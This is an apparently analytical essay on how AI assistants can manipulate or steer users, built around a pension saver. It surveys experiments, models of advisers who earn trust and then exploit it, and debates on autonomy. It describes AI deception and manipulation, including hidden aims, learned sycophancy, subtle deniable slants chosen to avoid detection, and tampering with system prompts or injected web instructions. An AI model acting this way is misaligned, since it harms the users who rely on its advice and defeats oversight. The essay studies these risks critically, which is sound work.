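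People who are free to edit an AI's draft don't necessarily do so. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political proposals, and an AI model turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and usually very little. Many of the drafts may have been accurate, since the AI was working from the writer's own rating, notes or text. But if people edit a slanted draft just as rarely, most of the slant will remain.

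Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in attitudes, according to Digital Watch. The AI warden described earlier, by contrast, roughly halved how often dishonest advisers succeeded. This may be because the warden commented on particular messages as they arrived, while a general warning leaves the writer to work out which suggestions are slanted.

### Adjusting to the user's reactions

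A leaflet is the same for every reader, but an assistant can change its approach in the middle of a conversation. Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off. In his account the person takes the place of the house, and the target is whatever a paying sponsor wants that person to do or believe. The system then

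1. tries some form of influence on the person
2. detects how they react
3. adjusts its tactics in response
4. repeats these steps until it achieves the aim.

Rosenberg's main example is a man wearing AI-powered glasses in a coffee shop. A carmaker has paid to influence him. While he is looking elsewhere, the glasses add a lifelike couple chatting at the next table. Sensors in the glasses track his gaze, pupils and perhaps breathing. Once he starts paying attention, the couple turn to the car they have just bought. If he seems interested in the engine, they talk more about performance, and if his attention drifts when they mention the sound system, they drop it. He thinks he is overhearing two customers and doesn't know that the glasses are adjusting the conversation to his reactions.

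Rosenberg describes what such a system could do but offers no measurements of its performance. The comparison with a thermostat probably overstates how well it would work, because a thermostat can measure the temperature it controls, but no sensor can measure a belief. Wider pupils, for example, might mean interest, dislike or only dimmer light.

The evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is also mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalization had only small effects. The agents in the trial by Sabour and colleagues could adapt from one turn to the next, but the researchers did not test a version that couldn't, so the trial can't show how much adapting contributed.

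A cruder feedback loop is possible without glasses, because the assistant can infer from the saver's replies how she is reacting. If she asks about fees, it can compare its fund with an even more expensive one. If she mentions that her sister lost money on shares, it can talk about safety. Good salesmen do this too, but Rosenberg points out that a platform can remember which tactics have worked on someone across many conversations. The person may think each conversation is with a different character, and learns nothing comparable in return.

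Adapting to someone can also reinforce the views they already hold. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) describes an experiment in which some AI agents matched their stance on self-driving cars to the user's. Attitudes did not change overall. But in an exploratory analysis of whether people's existing views had held or hardened, the agent that agreed with the user in a neutral manner reinforced those views most (72.9%). Most people's attitudes moved by no more than one point. Still, if the saver already has her money in the expensive fund, an assistant that aims to keep it there could do so just by agreeing with her.

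### Whether dependence makes people easier to steer

These experiments show that many people will follow a dishonest assistant after a single conversation, whether or not they depend on AI. People who worry about dependence make the further claim that the assistant's influence grows as people use it longer, trust it more or lose their own skills.

A simple model shows what a test of this would have to estimate. Let *Y* be how good a person's decision is, *M* be 1 if the assistant is manipulative and 0 if it is neutral, and *T* be how far the person's trust in AI is above or below average. Then

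*Y* = *a* + *bM* + *cT* + *d*(*M* × *T*).

Here *b* is the effect of a manipulative assistant on someone with average trust, and *d* is how much that effect changes as trust rises. If greater trust makes people easier to steer, *d* is negative. The same model works with months of use or lack of skill in place of trust.

#### Trust

Sabour and colleagues looked for personal characteristics associated with harmful shifts. People who trusted AI more made slightly worse financial decisions, but this result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). They found no sign of a link between trust in AI and emotional decisions (p = 0.73).

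This isn't good evidence that trust makes no difference, because the analysis has no *d* and estimates a single effect of trust across all three agents. Trust could lead a person to follow the manipulative agent into a bad choice and the neutral one into a good choice. In an invented example, extra trust moves people 0.3 points towards harm with either manipulative agent and 0.3 points towards the good option with the neutral agent. About two-thirds of participants had a manipulative agent, so the analysis would show a shift towards harm of only 0.1 points, even though trust had made people much easier to steer.

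People with lower self-esteem tended to make more harmful financial decisions (p = 0.03), which Sabour and colleagues take as a sign that less confident people defer more to AI. But the analysis tested 27 factors besides the type of agent in each of two domains. Two of those 54 tests gave significant results, and chance alone would be expected to produce two or three.

Trust did matter in the experiments on wrong answers, where Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI were much more likely to follow a chatbot's faulty answer. Someone who accepts an assistant's mistaken figure for a fee would presumably accept a deliberately false one too, since she can't tell them apart. But Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more also responded more when it corrected a false belief. Trust seems to make people more responsive to an assistant in general, and whether that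 harms them depends on the assistant's aim.

#### Skill

Shaw and Nave also found that people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were much less likely to follow faulty answers. This is the best evidence here that reasoning skill protects people, though it comes from puzzles rather than from an assistant arguing for a hidden aim.

Akbulut and colleagues collected data that could help show whether financial knowledge makes people harder to steer. Participants in the finance studies answered three standard questions about interest, inflation and spreading risk, as well as questions about their AI literacy and attitudes to AI. But the main results don't compare how far people with high and low scores moved. If people who understood interest and inflation were just as easy to steer as those who didn't, that would weaken the argument that losing skills leaves savers exposed to manipulation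 by their own assistants.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the study that bears most directly on dependence, examined whether people notice manipulation rather than whether they resist it. Its 34 participants saw conversations in which one AI reply used a manipulative or deceptive technique and another did not. They readily spotted obvious cases, such as a chatbot claiming authority it didn't have or pushing a commercial agenda, but often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, which looked like ordinary chatbot behaviour. They were especially likely to miss such techniques when focused on a task, or when they relied on the AI and doubted their own judgement.

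We would expect that pattern if AI assistance makes people more dependent. But the study had 34 people read prepared conversations, so it supports running an experiment but can't reliably measure the effect. Recognizing a technique also doesn't always lead people to reject it, since a minority of participants accepted or even preferred techniques they had recognized, finding them comforting, convenient or entertaining.

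Shi and colleagues also cite research on manipulative website design, in which mild tricks more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild tricks, while aggressive ones caused a backlash. However, education is only a rough stand-in for skill, and it doesn't show whether people have lost a skill they once had.

#### Length of use

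None of these studies tests whether longer use makes people easier to steer. The steering experiments measured immediate effects, and none compared long-term users of an assistant with similar people who had never used one. Rani and colleagues followed people for a month and saw signs of growing reliance, but their chatbot was always honest.

The nearest evidence covers only a few conversations. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, people whose adviser had given four right answers in a row almost always gave up a correct answer to follow its wrong advice. But a few quiz questions can't show whether years of honest advice would make a saver more compliant than those participants were.

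Longer use could also make people harder to steer, but only if they find out when the assistant was wrong.

Rosenberg argues that deference will increase for another reason, which is that many people will defer blindly to an AI instead of thinking critically once they accept that it is smarter than they are in almost every way. He thinks this would make them much easier to manipulate. His supporting research is on how people defer to human experts, so his claim about AI remains a prediction.

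Dependence could increase the harm even if it doesn't make people more compliant. In the financial decisions Sabour and colleagues studied, the manipulative agent produced about 33 more harmful shifts per 100 decisions than the neutral one. If that rate stayed constant outside the experiment, someone who consulted a dishonest assistant on three purchases a year would make about one extra harmful shift, and someone who consulted it on thirty would make about ten. The second person would also make fewer choices alone, so she would have fewer chances to notice that the assistant's recommendations differ from what she would have chosen herself.

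## Who sets the assistant's aims, and when it does more harm than good

How often a saver meets a dishonest assistant depends on who can change its aims and what they would gain. A company that hopes to keep her as a customer for years has a reason to stay honest, but an advertiser, a government or an intruder may not.

### Points of control

The developer is the first to set an assistant's aims, through training. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe a common method. Developers train a model on a large body of text, then use people's judgements of its answers to build a preference model, which scores new answers by how much people would probably like them. The assistant learns to give answers that score well. Developers often also train it on a written description of how it should behave.

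Developers can train assistants to have different characters. Radsch (2026) notes in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* that Anthropic designed Claude to be "more open-minded and thoughtful", whereas Elon Musk's xAI wanted a witty and rebellious chatbot. A developer could use the same methods to make an assistant recommend one company's funds over others, and a saver who asked it for advice would find that bias very hard to detect.

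Whoever runs the assistant can also give it instructions that the model reads before each conversation and that users normally don't see. Changing these instructions is much quicker than retraining the model. Radsch mentions that xAI's chatbot, Grok, briefly censored unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. xAI said that an employee had changed the instructions without approval, and it reversed the change once users noticed. So an assistant can start serving different interests without any decision by the people who run the company.

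Governments can pressure developers. According to Radsch, the Chinese company DeepSeek slants its model's answers to fit Communist Party policy, as Chinese law requires, and Chinese developers train models to avoid mentioning Tiananmen. Her essay argues for new legal rights and doesn't measure how often slanted answers appear.

A change of ownership could turn an honest assistant into a dishonest one overnight. If a saver has found her assistant reliable for five years, the buyer gets her trust along with the software, even though that trust is based on how the assistant behaved under its previous owner. An intruder could also alter the assistant's stored instructions, or hide new ones in a web page that it reads while researching funds. The saver might not hear about the sale or the tampering.

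### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertisers may also pay to appear in the conversation. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. By 21 October it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites an estimate of about 60,000 active advertisers in early October, so many seem to have stopped. OpenAI said in August that its ad business was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year.

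ChatGPT's ads appear only on the Free and Go plans, so only people who pay little or nothing see them. OpenAI says the ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and it has introduced controls meant to keep ads out of sensitive conversations, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports.

If OpenAI keeps ads and answers separate, advertisers do not control the assistant, and a saver who sees an ad for a fund can still ask the assistant whether the fund is any good. Some ads will also be useful to her. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2024) point out that targeting can make ads more informative for some people while making it easier to manipulate others.

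This arrangement protects a saver only if she can tell the ad from the answer. AdExchanger reports that ads in ChatGPT first appeared in a shaded box with "sponsored" clearly visible at the top. The latest format has no box, and the label is off to one side. If she misses the label, she may trust the ad as she trusts the assistant.

In September OpenAI also began testing business-sponsored agents with some US advertisers. These could make advertising even harder to tell apart from advice, because a fund company that sponsors an agent would presumably want some say over what it recommends. OpenAI is looking for "more native ways" for businesses to deal with consumers in ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026).

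Advertising could also give the developer its own reason to build an assistant that prolongs conversations or encourages people to shop, even if no advertiser influences its answers. A company that charges a flat subscription earns nothing extra when the saver spends another hour talking to its assistant, but one that sells ads can show her more of them.

### Influence that nobody intended

An assistant can also steer people without anyone planning it. If users tend to approve of replies that agree with them, a preference model trained on their approval will score such replies highly, and the assistant will learn to agree. Researchers call this sycophancy, putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues note that most preference data records what people like at the time, which may differ from what is good for them later.

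Prediction can have a similar side effect, because a company that sells forecasts of what people will buy can make those forecasts more accurate either by understanding people better or by changing people to fit them. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes platforms changing users' preferences to make them more predictable. Nothing in the goal of minimizing errors favors the honest method of understanding people better. For example, a system that predicts which savers will buy an expensive fund could turn some of its wrong predictions into right ones by showing those savers the fund more often.

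Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model rewards harmful influence. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to confirm doubtful beliefs or make people's personal decisions for them, and collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. The share of harmful answers among those selected hardly changed as the sets grew, whereas it should have risen if the preference model favored them.

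This preference model neither removed the problem nor made it much worse. The prompts were artificial, and another model judged which answers were harmful, so the test is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

### What Anthropic found in Claude conversations

For ordinary use, the same researchers analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations and rate them, from none to severe, for three kinds of risk:

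- The assistant could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The user could adopt the assistant's moral judgements in place of their own.
- The user could hand over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their own values, such as what to write to a partner.

Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Distorted beliefs were the most common at this level, at 0.076%. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of this kind.

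Moderate or severe potential was much more common in personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up around 40% of the total. The decisions people handed over included financial ones.

The assistant rarely made things up in these conversations. More often, users looked for confirmation of something they already believed, and the assistant gave it. This differs from a case where an assistant secretly pushes an expensive fund, because here the user chooses the direction.

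#### Why approval is a poor safeguard

The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm were more likely than average to get a thumbs up.

Ratings stayed above average even when users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. They fell well below average when users had acted against their own values, often because those users said they regretted it. Ratings therefore seem to reflect the harm that people notice during the conversation. A saver who has just chosen an expensive fund with her assistant's help hasn't noticed any harm yet and would probably give the assistant a thumbs up.

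The comparison doesn't show that people prefer harmful answers. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply at the same point. Flagged conversations may also have differed in other ways, such as being longer or more personal, although the pattern was similar across subjects.

#### Limits of the study

The ratings measure potential for harm. A single conversation usually doesn't show whether harm followed, since someone who later regrets taking Claude's advice has little reason to come back and report it. The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they regretted or that didn't reflect their values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low.

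The AI raters were imperfect too. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts a "severe" conversation rated "moderate" as a success. The first screening step also missed roughly one in ten of the conversations the researchers wanted to find. And the results cover only Claude, so we can't infer from them how other companies' assistants behave.

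Potential for harm was higher in conversations where users showed more signs of depending on the assistant. This is relevant to whether dependence makes people easier to steer, but the evidence is weak because the same model rated both dependence and potential for harm from the same text. For example, a person who writes "tell me what to do" before every decision will, almost by definition, score high on both dependence and handing over decisions.

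In the feedback sample, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave feedback had changed.

None of these figures measures how often a controller deliberately steers users. The study looked for conversations that might distort someone's thinking, but a calm, accurate-sounding recommendation of the wrong fund could easily pass as good advice.

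### An adviser who earns trust and then spends it

Economists studied dishonest advisers long before chatbots existed. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. Advisers can prove reliable only through their actions, such as repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Even those with bad motives therefore have a reason to behave well for a time, and the theory describes when they benefit from exploiting the trust they have earned.

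Sobel assumes that a good adviser always tells the truth, so a single discovered lie exposes a bad adviser. Morris (1997), who extended this work, explains that the bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

A truthful answer is weaker evidence of good motives than it seems. Let *p* be the saver's estimate of the chance that her adviser is good, and *t* the chance that a bad adviser would have told the truth on this occasion. After one truthful answer, her estimate should become

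*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*).

If she starts at 50% and a bad adviser would tell the truth 80% of the time, ten truthful answers in a row should raise her estimate to about 90%. But if a bad adviser would tell the truth every time until the pension question came up, then *t* is 1, and the ten answers should leave her estimate at 50%. Years of correct currency conversions are evidence that the assistant can convert currencies. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model of people delegating decisions to AI, therefore treats honesty and ability as separate traits.

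A simplified version of the choice to cash in runs as follows. Let *G* be what the controller gains from one lie, *V* the value of the saver's future trust, and *d* the chance that she finds out. The lie pays when

*G* > *dV*.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a company earns £1,000 if its assistant lies to steer a customer into an expensive fund, but loses £3,000 in future subscriptions if she finds out. The company does better by being honest if she is certain to find out, but if the chance is only 10%, the lie costs it £300 on average and still earns £1,000.

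Pensions are a bad case because market swings can hide high fees for decades. In Morris's model, reputation can discipline the adviser because everyone learns the truth straight after each decision. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in models of this kind, the adviser typically builds trust early and then exploits it, which destroys the trust. A pension saver may keep trusting her adviser because she never learns that she was exploited.

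The points of control also differ in *V*. A developer with millions of subscribers would lose a lot if they left, but an intruder would lose nothing, so any gain is enough for him. The same goes for an employee who is about to resign, or a new owner who needs cash this year and doesn't expect to be in business for long.

#### When an honest adviser holds back

Morris found that concern for reputation can also make a good adviser less useful. He gives the example of an investment adviser who cares only about her clients, in a market where other advisers recommend stocks they want to get rid of. Recommending a stock makes her look like one of them, so she may keep quiet about a profitable trade so that clients will listen to her later.

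An honest assistant could face the same problem if its developer also sold pension funds. When the developer's own fund was the best choice, recommending it would look like self-dealing, so the assistant might learn to suggest something slightly worse. Morris found that if the present decision matters enough, a good adviser can tell the truth and accept the suspicion, but if it matters very little, the advice carries no useful information. Users' suspicion therefore protects them from bad advisers, but it may also lead good advisers to give them less useful advice.

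### Products that look better than they are

The client in Sobel's model is suspicious and reasons well. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) studies users who miss one important fact about the platform.

In their model, a platform offers a user one of several products at a time and sets the price. Each product is either good or bad. The user can't see which, but eventually learns that a product is bad through a disappointing experience. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something about them delays the disappointment. An expensive fund is glossy if a rising market hides its fees.

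The user knows that some bad products look good at first. Before AI, neither she nor the platform can tell which ones. With AI, the platform can work out which ones from the behaviour of similar customers. She doesn't realize this, so she learns nothing from the platform's choice to show her a particular product.

In the model, good products are never glossy, so the platform knows that every glossy product is bad. It can use this knowledge to steer her towards better products, or to sell her the bad ones that will take longest to disappoint her. Acemoglu and colleagues call these the helpfulness effect and the manipulation effect. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how long bad products stay glossy.

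Let gloss wear off at rate *ρ*, and let a bad product without gloss reveal itself at rate *γ*. Someone who keeps using a glossy product then discovers the truth after an average of

1/*ρ* + 1/*γ*.

If a bad product's gloss lasts three months on average and disappointment takes another six to set in, the user finds out the product is bad in about nine months. The platform gains little from so short a deception, and its knowledge makes her better off overall. If the gloss lasts ten years, the platform can profit from the bad product for a long time, and its knowledge makes her worse off than if AI had never arrived. The platform's profits rise in both cases, so a regulator can't use them to tell which case applies.

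The harm also grows with the number of products when gloss is long-lived. Suppose one product in ten is both bad and glossy. A platform with three products has a 27% chance of having at least one such product, and a platform with forty has a chance of over 98%. A saver might welcome a choice of forty funds, but the larger range also makes it more likely that a dishonest assistant will have a bad, glossy fund to recommend.

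All three results also appear in the journal version (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025). They are deduced from assumptions and use no data from real platforms. Much depends on the assumption that users never realize the platform can detect gloss. A saver who knew this would treat its recommendations more warily, as Sobel's client does. In the experiments on hidden aims, though, few participants mentioned suspecting their assistant's motives, which is closer to the user Acemoglu and colleagues describe.

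A chat assistant can also make a poor fund look attractive by describing it favorably or explaining away its first bad year, whereas their platform has to find products that already look attractive.

### A break-even test

An assistant that sometimes betrays its user can still be worth having if it stops enough outside manipulators. Let

- *f* be the share of the saver's decisions that outsiders try to manipulate
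- *u* be how often they succeed when she has no assistant
- *a* be how often they succeed when she has an honest one
- *s* be the share of her decisions in which the controller steers her
- *c* be how often the controller succeeds.

Without an assistant, others steer her in a share *fu* of her decisions. With one, the controller succeeds in a share *sc*. In the remaining decisions the assistant is honest, and outsiders succeed in a share (1 − *s*)*fa*. The assistant lowers the total if

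*sc* + (1 − *s*)*fa* < *fu*.

Collecting the terms in *s* gives

*s* < *f*(*u* − *a*) / (*c* − *fa*).

The warden experiment gives *u* = 0.654 and *a* = 0.304, and the first puzzle experiment with faulty chatbot answers gives *c* = 0.798. If outsiders target 10% of her decisions, the assistant does more good than harm as long as its controller steers fewer than about 4.6% of all her decisions. If outsiders target half, the limit is about 27%.

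Suppose a person makes 1,000 decisions and outsiders try to manipulate 100 of them. Without an assistant, she would give in to them about 65 times. With an assistant whose controller steers 20 decisions, the outsiders and the controller together would succeed about 46 times. If the controller steers 100, they would succeed about 107 times, and she would be better off without the assistant.

These limits only illustrate the method. The numbers come from experiments with different tasks and participants, and *c* comes from puzzles with tempting wrong answers, not from sales. All three rates also include people who would have chosen badly anyway. The table shows how much the limit changes under different assumptions.

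| Highest share of decisions the controller can steer before the assistant does net harm | Outsiders target 1% | Outsiders target 10% | Outsiders target 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 0.4% | 4.6% | 27% |
| A quarter of people would have chosen badly anyway | 0.6% | 6.5% | 34% |
| The saver lacks her assistant for a fifth of outsiders' attempts and has lost some skill | 0.3% | 3.4% | 22% |
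| Each decision steered by the controller costs five times as much | 0.1% | 0.9% | 4.6% |

The second row subtracts the same 25% from all three success rates. This leaves the protection, *u* − *a*, unchanged but shrinks the controller's real influence, so the limit rises.

The third row adds dependence, with outsiders assumed to succeed 75% of the time when they catch the saver without her assistant, compared with 65.4% if she had never used one. This lowers the limit by about a quarter at most. Skill loss of this size matters, but on these invented numbers much less than the controller's behaviour.

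Cost is the most important factor. A controller who can choose which decisions to steer will choose the profitable ones, so the fourth row may be closest to the pension case.

The limit also rises with *f*, so if cheap AI persuaders make manipulation by outsiders more common, imperfect assistants will become more worthwhile.

Nobody has measured *s* for a commercial assistant. If ChatGPT's ads don't affect its answers, they add nothing to *s*. A user has no practical way to check this from her own conversations, because she sees only the answer she got, not the one an honest assistant would have given.

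### When one controller reaches millions

The break-even test treats each saver separately, but one company can run the assistant for very many people. Asianet Newsable puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion a week. Average steering could be the same with one big controller as with many small ones, but the worst case would be far worse.

Suppose a million savers each chose a pension this year with help from an AI assistant. If every assistant came from a different company, and each company had an independent 1% chance of turning dishonest, about 10,000 savers would get a dishonest assistant, and the number would almost never exceed 10,500. If they all used the same assistant, and its controller had a 1% chance of turning dishonest, there would be a 99% chance that no savers got a dishonest assistant and a 1% chance that all of them did.

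The average value of *s* is 1% in both cases, below the limit of 4.6%. But if the single controller turns dishonest, *s* becomes 100% for everyone. On the figures above, with outsiders targeting a tenth of the decisions, the number of savers steered would rise from about 65,000 without assistants to about 800,000. A pension system could probably cope with 10,000 bad choices a year, but it would have much more trouble if most of a generation had put its savings in the same bad fund.

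A second opinion is also less useful when both people use the same assistant. The saver might ask her sister whether the recommendation sounds right, and her sister might ask the same assistant. The two would then agree without either having an independent reason.

Crude steering is riskier for a controller with many users. If each user has a one in 1,000 chance of recognizing a lie, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 1,000 users and almost 100% with 10,000. Users can also compare answers, and a change as blunt as Grok's is easy to spot when so many people are looking. In the simplified Sobel test, such a controller has a higher *d* and risks every user's future trust at once.

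This should lead a careful controller to prefer small slants that look like honest mistakes or reasonable opinions. If an assistant put a slightly worse fund first in one pension conversation out of five, a user who noticed would have trouble persuading anyone that it was deliberate. Telling the slant from chance would require comparing thousands of conversations, and the controller could keep profiting until someone did.

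Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes how an early leader among these tools could be hard to displace even if it didn't deserve its lead, because people adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that are widely used. The leading tool could also recommend itself and criticise its rivals. Forethought thinks a mediocre tool may be more likely to win this way than a deliberately manipulative one. These are predictions, and people do switch between chatbots now, though they may be less likely to if their own judgement has weakened.

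## Whether dependence is itself a loss of autonomy

A saver might use an honest assistant for thirty years, never deal with a seller without it, and retire on a good pension. Nobody has manipulated her, and she has lost no money. But she can no longer choose a fund on her own, and the company that runs the assistant could have changed its advice at any time.

Whether she has lost autonomy depends on what it takes to govern oneself by one's own reasons and values. On one view, the assistant has made her more autonomous, because her choices now fit her aims better. On another, it has become part of her own thinking, so she was never relying on anyone else. Some would say her dependence is no worse than anyone's dependence on a doctor. Others would say the company has dominated her all along, however well it treated her.

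### Better reasoning in the service of one's own aims

The argument that an assistant increases autonomy has three premises:

1. People govern themselves to the extent that their choices follow from their own reasons and values.
2. Choosing in that way takes knowledge of the facts and some skill in working out which option serves one's values.
3. A good assistant supplies facts and helps with the working out.

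A person with a good assistant is more autonomous than she would be alone. Suppose a saver wants a secure income at 70 and doesn't care about beating the market. Alone, she picks the fund with the best recent returns and doesn't notice the fee. Nobody interfered with that choice, but it served her aims badly. With the assistant's help, she picks a cheap, steady fund that suits her.

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, apply a similar idea to values. They suggest training a language model on a person's writing, or on other information about them, to help them understand their own morality. A saver with such an adviser might learn that she has turned down every risky investment she has been offered, and conclude that security matters more to her than she had thought.

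Refusing help can also reduce autonomy. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, describes a dilemma in which complex decisions overwhelm people who face them alone, while people who accept help may let someone else control how their options are arranged. A saver choosing among forty funds without help may simply tick the first box, and so exercise little autonomy.

But having one's aims served is different from governing oneself. A rich child's trustees may invest her money exactly as she would wish, but she still isn't running her own affairs. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* raises a similar worry about legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposed "Choice Engine", an AI system that would correct for a person's biases and steer them towards what it calculates they really want. The person could still choose any option, but the worry is that the system would be so convenient,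 and right so often, that people would stop wanting to overrule it.

A defender of augmentation can answer that handing over a decision is sometimes an autonomous act, as when someone hires an accountant. The saver can also keep governing her choice if she weighs the reasons for it herself. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, designs an adviser around this idea, which he calls co-reasoning. The adviser and the user give each other reasons and question them, and the user decides.

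This is a good reply, but it applies to only some ways of using an assistant. If the assistant explains that a fund's fee would take about a third of her savings and she rejects the fund because of that, the reason is hers even though she didn't discover it. If the assistant only names a fund to buy, her one reason for buying it is that the assistant is usually right. That can be a decent reason, but she can't tell when the assistant stops being reliable.

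Some choices also can't be improved by more reasoning of this kind. The saver may have to decide whether to put more into her pension or spend the money while her children are young. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that if the values of the options don't settle which choice is rational, AI doesn't change that. Queloz (2025) argues that people's values don't form a tidy system, and that this limits what any AI moral adviser can do. Lang reports that he also objects that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". A forecast that the saver will be cautious gives her no reason to be. Lang agrees that AI shouldn't relieve people of such decisions, but thinks the objection works only against advisers that dictate an answer.

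### Whether a tool can be part of the thinker

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he expects to need. As Lang recounts, Otto trusts his notebook as though its contents were stored in his own memory. If the notebook really does the work of memory, it is tempting to count it as part of his mind. Applied to AI, the argument would be:

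1. Whether something is part of a person's thinking depends on what it does for them, and being outside the skull doesn't disqualify it.
2. A tool that is always at hand, and that its user trusts automatically, can do what memory or reasoning does.
3. Using one's own memory or reasoning is not dependence on somebody else.

A saver who consults a reliable AI assistant on her phone about every fund would then be no more dependent than one who remembers the fees. Taking her phone away would be more like damaging her memory than removing an adviser.

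Suppose someone borrows Otto's notebook overnight and changes an address in it. The next morning he will go to the wrong place without doubting it, because he trusts the notebook automatically. That same trust made the notebook resemble memory. If Otto checked every entry against another source, he would be safer, but he would be treating the notebook more like a witness than like his own memory.

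One response is that the notebook stops being part of Otto's mind once somebody else can write in it. An assistant whose controller can change its aims would then never count as part of its user's mind, and the argument would not apply to most commercial assistants. The other response is that the notebook is still part of Otto's mind, so the intruder has tampered with his mind. On this view, the assistant is still part of the saver's thinking, but secretly changing its instructions wrongs her more seriously than a seller's lie would. Neither response shows that she can safely rely on the assistant.

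Defenders can point out that other people alter ordinary memories too. A lawyer's leading question can change what a witness remembers, yet we still consider the memory hers. This is a fair objection to requiring a tool that nobody else can influence. However, the lawyer can influence the witness only through what she hears and can't choose exactly what she will remember, while whoever controls an assistant can choose its exact recommendation and deliver it to every user at once.

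An assistant also differs from Otto's notebook, which contains what Otto wrote, because it produces sentences its user has never seen, from training that somebody else chose. Philosophers call outside supports for thinking scaffolding, and people can build scaffolding that serves themselves at the user's expense. For example, a shopper uses a supermarket's layout to remember what she needs, while the shop arranges the shelves to sell her more. Using the shelves to think gives her no say in how they are arranged.

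The argument is most convincing for tools that their users can inspect and that nobody else can rewrite. A saver's own spreadsheet of fund fees nearly meets both conditions. Her AI assistant does much more for her, but it is much less clearly her own, because she can inspect less of it and others can change it.

### Experts, sextants and lost skills

Most people can't read an X-ray, service a boiler or check the water supply. They rely on others who can, and we don't usually think this makes them less self-governing. Sharma and colleagues, whose measurements of Claude conversations appeared earlier, accept that deference is not a problem in itself. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority.

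They also distinguish losing a skill from losing power. In their account, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A lost skill disempowers her only if it was integral to seeing the situation accurately, sensing what matters to her, or acting on her values. Their example is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS. She has lost a skill and changed her behaviour, but they don't think she is less empowered.

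Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, make a similar concession about programmers. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if she produces better programs with AI than she did without it. People often give up autonomy over a small task to gain more of it over a larger goal. By this reasoning, a saver may lose nothing important by forgetting how to calculate compound fees, provided she still gets the retirement she wants.

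Navigating by the stars, the skill lost in the GPS example, is surely a way of seeing accurately. The sailor can safely forget it only because GPS gives her position at least as well. So we have to ask both what a skill was for and whether something dependable has replaced it. If somebody broadcasts false satellite signals, a sailor who can no longer use a sextant is less likely to notice and may run aground.

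The same goes for reading a fee table. A saver who has lost the skill still knows what she is paying as long as the assistant reads the table honestly. If the controller changes the assistant's aims, she ends up with false beliefs and a bad fund because she can't read the table herself. She may have been disempowered overnight, though she hasn't changed.

#### Why an assistant is harder to defer to than a map

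Buijsman and colleagues argue that most tools give some warning when something goes wrong. A driver whose GPS sends her into a field knows there is a problem, and a broken shovel looks and feels broken. Radiologists learn to recognize when a patient has moved or breathed during a scan, and pilots memorize what to do when a warning light comes on. But AI systems usually give no dependable sign that a particular answer is bad.

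To be autonomous, people need to know when to trust their own thinking and their tools, an ability psychologists call metacognition. If a saver feels equally confident whether her assistant is right or wrong, she can't tell whether a choice is bringing her closer to what she wants. Buijsman and colleagues conclude that this lack of warning reduces her autonomy while she uses the system, before any skill has had time to fade.

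That conclusion seems too strong if it covers everyone who can't judge the advice they get. Patients usually can't tell when a doctor has made a mistake either, but they can ask a second doctor who trained elsewhere, and the first can lose her licence for dishonesty. Expertise is easier to depend on when someone other than the person relying on it can check it.

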